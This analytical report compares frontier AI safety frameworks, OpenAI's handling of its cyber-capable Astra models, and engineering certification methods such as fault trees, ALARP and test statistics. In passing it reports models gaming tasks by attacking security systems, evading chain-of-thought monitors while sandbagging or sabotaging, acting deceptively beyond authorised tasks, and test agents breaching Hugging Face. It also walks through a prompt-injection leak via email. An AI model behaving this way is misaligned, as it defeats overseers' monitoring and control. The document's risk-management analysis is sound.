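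Nobody could list every possible use of an AI model, but the abilities that could help kill thousands of people may make quite a short list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks just three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. If that list is right, a reviewer doesn't need to know what kind of customer will use the model.

The approach also spares developers from building unnecessary safeguards. If a model can't help somebody build a biological weapon, its developer need not spend months defending it against people who want that help. Until 2025, OpenAI relied on this argument for its own models, which it judged too weak to cause severe harm in the tracked areas even without safeguards. Publishing the thresholds early also makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad test result, which will be tempting when its product is finished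 and a rival is about to launch.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive makes a broader argument for testing and safeguards (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that whether somebody can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developer puts in place and how it tests them. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is a throw of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

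Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, but the policies now have some legal force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that published frontier safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

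### OpenAI's cyber threshold, step by step

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which the developer specifies the required measures beforehand. OpenAI's cybersecurity rules are a good example because the company applied its highest cyber threshold for the first time in August and September 2026, to a model called Astra.

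OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must also be measurable. The harm must be one that people could not have caused with the tools available in about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria. Cybersecurity meets them because someone acting alone with a sufficiently capable model might hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

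OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, with the right tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks that exploit them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

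Next, every covered model goes through automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version that rarely refuses, with the best supporting software available, to try to match what a skilled attacker could get from the model. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later find a better method. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the scores and can ask for slower and more expensive tests, such as attacks by human experts.

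OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence behind the company's decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer itself, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

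OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. This seems reasonable, but it required judgement because the threshold refers to "many" systems without giving a number, and the detailed examples cover browser software and one operating system.

### Safeguards, residual risk and the decision on Astra

For a model at the High cyber threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. In April 2025 it had not yet specified the development safeguards, so it promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached Critical until it had.

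OpenAI halted only some of its training in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. Some training had also stopped for two weeks after agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber tests compromised Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says that smaller-scale training continued while the largest planned run was on hold. That run restarted on August 28.

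In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18 it was still promising to do so, and said it needed to go beyond its existing approach. In effect, OpenAI was working out what the Critical standard required while deciding whether Astra met it. The delay was a real burden, and OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Even so, the main advantage of an if-then commitment is that the developer decides in advance what it will do if the condition is met.

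OpenAI judges residual risk by listing the ways severe harm could still happen and estimating how well its safeguards block each one. It considers harm by malicious users separately from harm a model does on its own. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Software that screens conversations is meant to catch some of the rest. To test for misbehaviour, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

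One worse result in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) was that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. Astra escaped detection when testers told it to underperform deliberately, and it could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI replied that these were artificial tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. This is a fair point about how likely trouble is, but the monitors are there in case the alignment tests have missed something, so evidence that Astra can evade the monitors makes the alignment tests more important.

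In the last step, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation about release, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI initially limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

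### Where other frameworks draw the line

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that the policies tend to share, such as conditions for halting development and plans for when to test. It also notes that each policy reflects a distinct approach to managing risk.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's framework set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Anthropic has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. A developer that used both would reach Anthropic's threshold much sooner than OpenAI's Critical one, although OpenAI also has a lower threshold, at which every researcher in effect gains a capable mid-career assistant.

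Anthropic also assesses risk across many models at once. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a chain of numbered claims about the risk from misaligned models, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It then lists ways the argument could fail, including that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. This approach is closer to an overall judgement of risk than a pass or fail on one test, but it is harder for an outsider to check against a fixed threshold.

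Anthropic (2026) has revised its policy often. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and version 3.4 on July 8, with three others in between. The company publishes a marked-up copy with each of the later versions, so readers can see what changed.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It defines severe harm to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the figures in the company's Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its top cyber tier is nearly identical to the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, so the lower bar for severe harm has not led to a lower top threshold for cyber ability.

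### What developers decided in 2026

Anthropic applied its biology thresholds to several models during the year. In February, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes the company's warning that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the danger it had in mind (Anthropic, 2026).

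In the September system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

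These decisions depend heavily on the burden of proof. A developer can treat a threshold as crossed when tests show that the model has the ability, or when they fail to rule it out. OpenAI has sometimes used the second, more cautious rule. It can lead a developer to add safeguards that a model turns out not to need, which is annoying for legitimate biologists but much better than leaving out safeguards that it does need.

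*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further with its threshold for AI research. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, the company wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. A developer can therefore cross a threshold that none of its existing models has crossed, and a policy of only testing models before release would miss that.

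In the best-known refusal to release a model in 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because of its behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

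OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest cyber threshold and, less than a month later, held back a successor because of how it behaved. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must add protection when a model crosses a threshold, and evidence that the model reliably follows instructions and human values can count as part of that protection. A model that exceeds its authority may therefore be held back even when an equally capable model that behaves well is released. The two models' cyber scores alone were not enough to predict which one OpenAI would release.

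OpenAI has since given more weight to how its models behave. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on November 18, organises safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

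### How the frameworks score against established risk management

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, examined what the twelve frameworks commit companies to do. They wrote 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. They scored every company on every criterion, making 780 judgements in total, and gave quotations and reasons for each.

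Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from measures that at least one competitor had already promised.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score if a company adopted every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
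| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The last row, risk analysis and evaluation, matters most for this view of release because it covers how a developer connects a model's ability to the amount of risk it will accept. Even the best practices combined scored only 39% on it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

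Stelling and colleagues also found that companies kept wide discretion over critical decisions. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for actions as important as pausing development, and they often did not make clear who had the final say. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Some companies weakened commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

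The 18% score reflects which commitments companies have put in writing, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement. Their benchmark comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, so a company with a different idea of good risk management would lose points. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions. The finding about vague language is more robust because anyone can check the quotations, and Astra's release under the words "sufficiently minimize" suggests that the problem persisted.

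### Ability is only one part of risk

A common objection to thresholds builds on Ziosi and colleagues' warning that a capability result does not measure risk. Suppose two developers have models with identical scores on a cyber test, and a criminal who used either one to attack a hospital would have a 10% chance of success. The first developer serves 50 vetted security firms, and there is a 1% chance that somebody at one of them will try such an attack in the next year. The second lets anybody download its model, which raises the chance of an attempt to 80%.

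- Vetted access: 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% chance of a successful attack in a year
- Open download: 0.80 × 0.10 = 8% chance of a successful attack in a year

The second release is 80 times as risky, yet a rule based only on the test score would treat the two models alike. The score also doesn't reflect the severity of an attack, and a successful attack on a large hospital would do more harm than one on a dental practice.

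Developers reply that crossing the threshold only triggers an inquiry into who will have access, what they could do and how well the safeguards work, and that they consider likelihood during this inquiry. OpenAI, for example, says that if it plans to release a model's weights, its tests should include retraining the model, because attackers could then do the same. The company also says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

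There is also good reason to measure ability first, because nobody has useful statistics on how often AI helps cause a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. If a model plainly cannot help with an attack, the risk of that attack through the model is close to zero however many people try, and a developer can act on that finding without estimating anybody's intentions.

That reply was most convincing when models were weak. Once a model has crossed the threshold, low ability no longer limits the risk, and the decision depends on estimates of misuse and of how well safeguards work. Those estimates are harder to make and, judging by the scores above, companies had done less to define acceptable results. OpenAI promises to keep residual risk within "acceptable levels" with "appropriate safety margins", but it does not give a maximum probability when explaining how it judges this, whereas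 supporters of certification would require a numerical limit.

As a modest improvement, Zhang suggests that developers state exactly which attacker they have in mind before they run a test. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A reader could then tell whether "novice" means a lone student with a month and $500 or a well-funded group with a year. This would help people estimate the missing probabilities for the right attacker, though it would not provide them.

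### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

Another objection is that marginal risk depends partly on what competitors do. In the dental practice's case, it depended on whether the comparison was with paper files or a rival's unprotected server. AI developers also have to choose a baseline, but theirs can rise every time somebody releases a model.

OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. A sensible argument for this is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, strict refusals may prevent little harm while still blocking security staff who need the model to repair their own systems. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges safeguards.

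A comparison of this kind arose before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Zhang recounts that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, but that open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The new model therefore added little to what open-weight models could already do, though it would have added much more if no such models had existed.

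A simplified example shows how the total can rise. Suppose the models available in January create a 1% chance per year of a severe cyberattack. Five developers each promise never to release a model that adds more than 0.2 percentage points to the current risk. Each developer releases two models during the year, each adding exactly 0.2 points.

- After the first release: 1.0% + 0.2 = 1.2%
- After the fifth: 1.0% + (5 × 0.2) = 2.0%
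- After the tenth: 1.0% + (10 × 0.2) = 3.0%

Every developer has kept its promise, and each of the ten safety reports accurately describes an increase of 0.2 points, but the risk has tripled. If the developers had instead agreed to stay within one point of January's level, the sixth release would have exceeded that limit.

The example assumes that the risks add up, which is the main point in dispute. If attackers switch from an old model to a new one that is no better for their purposes, the total risk may hardly change. If the new model is easier to use, or attracts people who would not otherwise have attempted an attack, the total rises. Testing the model alone cannot show which is happening. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this practice could let standards weaken across the industry.

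Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the other developer had released such a model, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it allows a large drop in protection. If a rival blocks 50% of attacks and OpenAI goes from blocking 95% to 60%, OpenAI is still more protective, but the share of attacks that get through its safeguards rises from 5% to 40%.

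The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but it also depends on the baseline. An assessor who takes the rival's model as given may find that the change adds almost no risk, because attackers could use the rival's model anyway. If the rival later repairs its safeguards, OpenAI's model becomes the easier target because its safeguards are still weakened. Requiring OpenAI to restore its original safeguards whenever the rival's improve would solve this particular problem.

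OpenAI already uses some fixed baselines. Its High threshold for biology compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and its self-improvement thresholds refer to 2024. A model that meets one of these thresholds still meets it after competitors catch up. But the company can still take competitors into account when it decides how strong the safeguards must be.

Shared rules would help more than one company's promise. OpenAI says it will work with other frontier developers on common standards and support compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Such standards could fix the baseline date and limit the total increase in risk. Someone would then have to add up the risk from every company's models, and no single developer has the information to do that.

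## The view that AI should be certified as safe before release, as aircraft and medicines are

Under a frontier safety framework, a developer looks for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards when it finds them. An aircraft manufacturer faces a stricter rule, because it must show that a design is safe enough before an airline can carry passengers in it. Some safety engineers want the same rule for AI. A developer would have to show that the risk from its system is below a stated limit, and a lack of evidence would count against release.

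### Why safety engineers want a limit

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes the most forceful case for this view. Both authors work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and their main concern is AI in military systems and critical infrastructure. They argue that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering but dropped the requirement that made them useful, which is to gather evidence that a system stays below a limit on risk that society has already accepted. Companies instead make claims in their frameworks such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining a catastrophe, so it is hard to see what test result would contradict them.

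OpenAI's release of Astra shows what a limit would add. The model refused 91.5% of the cyberattack requests in OpenAI's tests, so its refusals failed 8.5% of the time. Engineers rate a protective device by how often it fails when needed, using a scale called the Safety Integrity Level (SIL). In the version that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a SIL 1 device fails 1% to 10% of the time and a SIL 4 device 0.001% to 0.01% of the time. Astra's failure rate is near the weak end of SIL 1. The comparison is rough, because the testers were looking for requests that would get through and OpenAI has other layers of protection. But an engineer would have worked out beforehand how much protection the system needed, and OpenAI's framework gives no such figure.

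Capability thresholds could still have a place in a stricter system. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) derives them from a risk tolerance, a level of risk the developer will not exceed. After setting the tolerance, the developer models how harm could happen and uses the model to pair each level of capability with a minimum standard for safeguards. Any two of the risk tolerance, the capability level and the safeguard standard determine the third.

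Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance per year that its AI enables a major cyberattack, and that experts estimate an AI that scores above a certain level on a test would raise that chance to 20% if it had no safeguards.

- Share of the risk that may remain: 1% ÷ 20% = 5%, so the safeguards must remove 95% of it
- If the best safeguards remove only 80%: the unprotected risk can be at most 1% ÷ 0.20 = 5%, so the developer needs a less capable model

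Campos and colleagues think that developers will often be in the second position, because few safeguards work against the most serious risks. They want developers to do most of this modelling before the final training run, so that it does not delay release.

The 20% is the difficult part. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts. For example, a panel could estimate which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. Experts can answer such questions, but there are few past cases to check their answers against.

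### The limits in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

The best-known limit comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) says that each kind of failure that would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this number comes from an overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can contribute at most one per billion hours.

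A manufacturer cannot get FAA approval with a calculated probability alone. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it treats a good calculation as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence". It does not require the calculation for evacuation equipment, because so many factors can lead to an emergency evacuation that it could not define suitable scenarios. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could follow this precedent and require specific safeguards when nobody can calculate a probability.

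*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, classes a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, the figures are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Khlaaf and Myers West recount that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, had proposed one in 10,000 as an upper bound for nuclear power because people accept about that much risk in everyday life.

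These figures guide inspectors but are not law. The ONR explains that the Health and Safety at Work Act requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Since a 1949 case about a miner's death, British courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

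ALARP can require a company to reduce risk further even after it has met the limit. Suppose an AI developer has shown that its system poses a one in 50,000 risk of death per year to any one person, and that a better monitor would halve this risk for 1% of the system's revenue. If the only rule were a limit of one in 10,000, the developer could skip the monitor, but ALARP would require it to install the monitor or show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK version of the EPR reactor compares calculated risks with the regulator's targets, but uses the result to support its ALARP argument, not to replace it.

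Drug regulators compare a medicine's benefits with its harms for a particular illness, rather than setting a single limit on deaths per patient. They may therefore approve a cancer drug with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. An AI regulator that copied this approach would have to ask what a system is for and who gains from it.

By these standards, proposals for AI are still very loose. Campos and colleagues give an example of a possible limit, a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. That is 10,000 times the level at which the ONR considers the risk of 100 or more deaths unacceptable. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the figure is only an illustration and an attack on infrastructure may kill nobody, but a nuclear inspector would probably still find the limit alarming.

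### How engineers calculate very small risks

A manufacturer can't fly an aircraft for billions of hours to see whether it crashes, so it calculates small probabilities from larger ones. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through its possible causes. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) describes this as the "how could it happen" approach. If the event requires several independent failures, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. For example, if an aircraft loses control only when three separate hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in that hour, the combined chance is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. The analyst adds the probabilities when any one of the causes would be enough, which is accurate if they are small.

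Failure-mode analysis goes in the other direction. The analyst lists each part, the ways it could fail and the effect of each failure on the rest of the system. A pump, for example, might stop, leak or run too fast. The method works well for pumps because manufacturers have records of how often pumps fail.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that hardware often fails at random, as parts wear out or are damaged, while software fails because of mistakes in its design. Industries such as aviation therefore require more rigorous development methods for more critical software instead of relying on measured failure rates. But many of these methods do not work on machine-learning models, because a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Khlaaf concludes that fault trees and failure-mode analysis are unsuitable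 for AI-based systems, and recommends methods that examine the whole system, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E.

Two years later, Khlaaf and Myers West criticised AI companies for replacing fault trees and failure-mode analysis with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. This position can be reconciled with the earlier one, though the two seem inconsistent. Engineers can draw a fault tree for the system around a model, including its permissions and human checks, as long as they don't treat the model as a part with a known failure rate.

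Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, are more optimistic about the nuclear approach. Probabilistic risk assessment combines methods such as fault trees to estimate the risk of a whole plant. It normally assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Wisakanto and colleagues replace the list of a plant's parts with a list of the AI system's abilities, areas of knowledge, affordances and possible areas of impact. For each item, the assessor works out what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it could plausibly be and the others stayed the same. This includes harm from incompetence, such as misunderstanding a request, and harm from competence, such as succeeding at something nobody wanted.

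The assessor then traces how each ability could lead to the harm, and estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that this is less precise than a detailed study of one danger, but they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Giving a broad range of probabilities is honest, but it may not settle whether a system meets a limit. This could happen if a path to disaster has four independent steps and experts can say only that each has a probability between 3% and 30%.

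- Lowest estimate: 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 = about one in 1.2 million
- Highest estimate: 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = about one in 120

If these were yearly risks of death to a member of the public, the lowest would be broadly acceptable to the ONR, and the highest would be about 80 times the level it considers unacceptable. The calculation is still useful for finding the steps where better evidence or stronger safeguards would help most.

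### A safety case for the email assistant

A safety case brings this work together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In UK nuclear regulation, the operator has to build the case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation decides whether it justifies permission. A safety case starts with an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that the overall claim for any AI system should be that, within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle".

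Suppose the dental practice wants to show that the chance of its email assistant sending a patient's records to a malicious stranger is below one in 10,000 per year. The practice must first describe the conditions in which the claim holds. Khlaaf calls these conditions the operational design domain, a term borrowed from self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. For the practice, the domain might be one mailbox, one set of patient files and a manager who approves every message before it is sent.

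The practice then draws a fault tree. For a hostile email to cause the leak, everything in this table has to happen:

| Event | Figure used | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile email arrives | 20 per year | A guess, since nobody knows how many to expect |
| The model follows the email's instructions | 15% | The small STRIDE-AI test of a different chatbot; nobody has a figure for attackers who adapt |
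| The permission check fails to protect the file | 1% | An assumption that the practice could test |
| The manager approves the message | 10% | An assumption that the practice could test with mock emails |

The expected number of leaks is 20 × 0.15 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.003 per year, or 30 times the limit. If the practice improved the permission check until it failed only once in 10,000 attempts, the expected number would fall to 0.00003, well below the limit. This is a good reason to draw the tree even with poor numbers. The practice can't do much about the first two rows, but it can work on the permission check and measure the improvement.

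The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. An email convincing enough to fool the model may also produce a draft that fools a busy manager. If the manager approved every such draft, the expected number of leaks would rise tenfold to 0.0003, which is above the limit again. This is why the FAA tells manufacturers to look for failures with a common cause.

The tree also covers only one path. It omits others, such as the assistant attaching the wrong patient's file by mistake or a thief stealing the manager's password. An analyst who leaves out a path in effect gives it a probability of zero. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI, because engineers designed them for mature technology, and a case that omits unknown risks may create a false sense of safety. A related criticism is that people who write safety cases look mainly for evidence in their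 favour. Khlaaf and Myers West reply by pointing to "defeaters", explicit counterarguments that the case has to answer. Defeaters should help with this bias, but they can't supply a missing probability.

A frontier developer would have much larger gaps in its case, such as not knowing how many people will try to make a biological weapon with its chatbot next year. Khlaaf calls estimating failure probabilities in AI an open problem and does not try to solve it.

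Supporters of certification have a strong answer to this. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody has shown that it is acceptable, so the developer should not get a certificate. The ONR likewise expects a more rigorous demonstration where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain.

But a strict rule could also keep out systems that are safer than what people use now. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That makes sense for choosing military targets, but it seems reasonable to judge a booking assistant by whether it sends out the wrong file more often than a receptionist does. European transport regulation offers some precedent for this comparison. Ziosi and colleagues note that a principle used there, called GAMAB, requires a new system to add no more risk than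 the existing state of the art.

### Certifying a use or certifying a model

Aviation regulators certify particular designs, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf concludes from this that assessors should evaluate a general-purpose model separately for each intended use, rather than try to judge it for every conceivable task. This makes the work manageable, and it suits the dental practice, which knows what it will use its assistant for.

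Certifying an AI system for a specific use helps less with a public chatbot, which has no single intended use. A user who wants to write malware with it will try whether or not anyone has certified that use. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime. That is true, but governments control nuclear proliferation partly by restricting who can obtain the material, and certifying a booking assistant does not restrict access to the model behind it.

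Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes certifying the model rather than its individual uses. Independent bodies would test a potentially dangerous model together with its safeguards, and a regulator would then authorise the release or require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. In time, developers might also need a safety case, like those for nuclear plants, to get approval for a large training run. Certifying the model would cover misuse better, but the regulator would know much less about the settings in which people would use it. The two approaches could work together, with one approval for releasing a model and another for using it in a hospital, for example.

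### What a run of clean tests can prove

Testing can supply some of the missing numbers. Suppose the assistant has a probability p of failing on any one test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate still consistent with a clean run at 95% confidence, a statistician sets this equal to 5%:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
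- For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three".

| Clean tests in a row | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 150 (the size of the STRIDE-AI test) | 1 in 50 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

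A single aircraft would have to fly without a catastrophic failure for about 342,000 years to reach the bottom row, so manufacturers rely on calculation. The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. Regulators keep monitoring medicines after approval because a trial with 3,000 patients may easily miss a fatal reaction that affects one person in 10,000.

Running 30,000 tests may be feasible for software, but the assistant has to pass all of them. If it fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim. If the tester or an automated grader notices only half of the failures, the tester needs 60,000 tests even when no failures are noticed.

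It also matters whether the limit applies to each email or to each year. Suppose the assistant handles 50,000 emails a year. A failure rate of one in 10,000 per email would mean about five failures a year. To show by testing alone that the chance of any failure in a year was below one in 10,000, the practice would have to show a rate below one in 500 million per email, which would take about 1.5 billion clean tests.

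The rule also assumes that real use resembles the tests, but attackers deliberately choose inputs that make the assistant fail. Suppose one possible email in a million contains wording that gets the assistant to hand over a file. A test of 30,000 random emails has a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds the wording can put it in every email, and the assistant will fail almost every time. The practice needed to know how hard the wording would be to find, but the tests measured only how rare it was.

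The bound can also fail without an attacker. Suppose all the test emails are in English, but 2% of the practice's patients write in Polish, and the assistant mishandles 1% of their messages. Even if it makes no mistakes in English, its overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 5,000, which is twice the limit that the 30,000 clean tests seemed to establish. Testers can also overestimate the assistant's reliability by rewording the same 50 emails hundreds of times, because a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too.

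### What existing certificates cover

Companies can already get certificates for AI products or for how they manage AI. None of the main schemes shows that a frontier model's risk is below a stated level.

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor describes the product's security functions, the threats they should resist and the conditions of use. A licensed laboratory checks those claims, and a national body certifies a particular version in a particular configuration. The scheme's best-known ratings, from EAL1 to EAL7, reflect how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how likely it is to fail. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 under a profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users. The certificate could be accurate and still give a buyer little reason to expect Windows to withstand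 determined hackers. An assessor could certify the access controls around a language model in the same way, but it would be much harder to support a claim that the model itself resists prompt injection.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to organisations rather than to individual AI systems. An auditor checks whether a company has a management system for AI, with policies, responsibilities and procedures for assessing risk. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification. Khlaaf, writing while the standard was still a draft, warned that people often confuse managing an organisation's risks with assessing the risks of a system. Ziosi and colleagues add that the standard mainly addresses narrow AI. A company could follow the standard and still sell a model that is unsafe to use with patient records.

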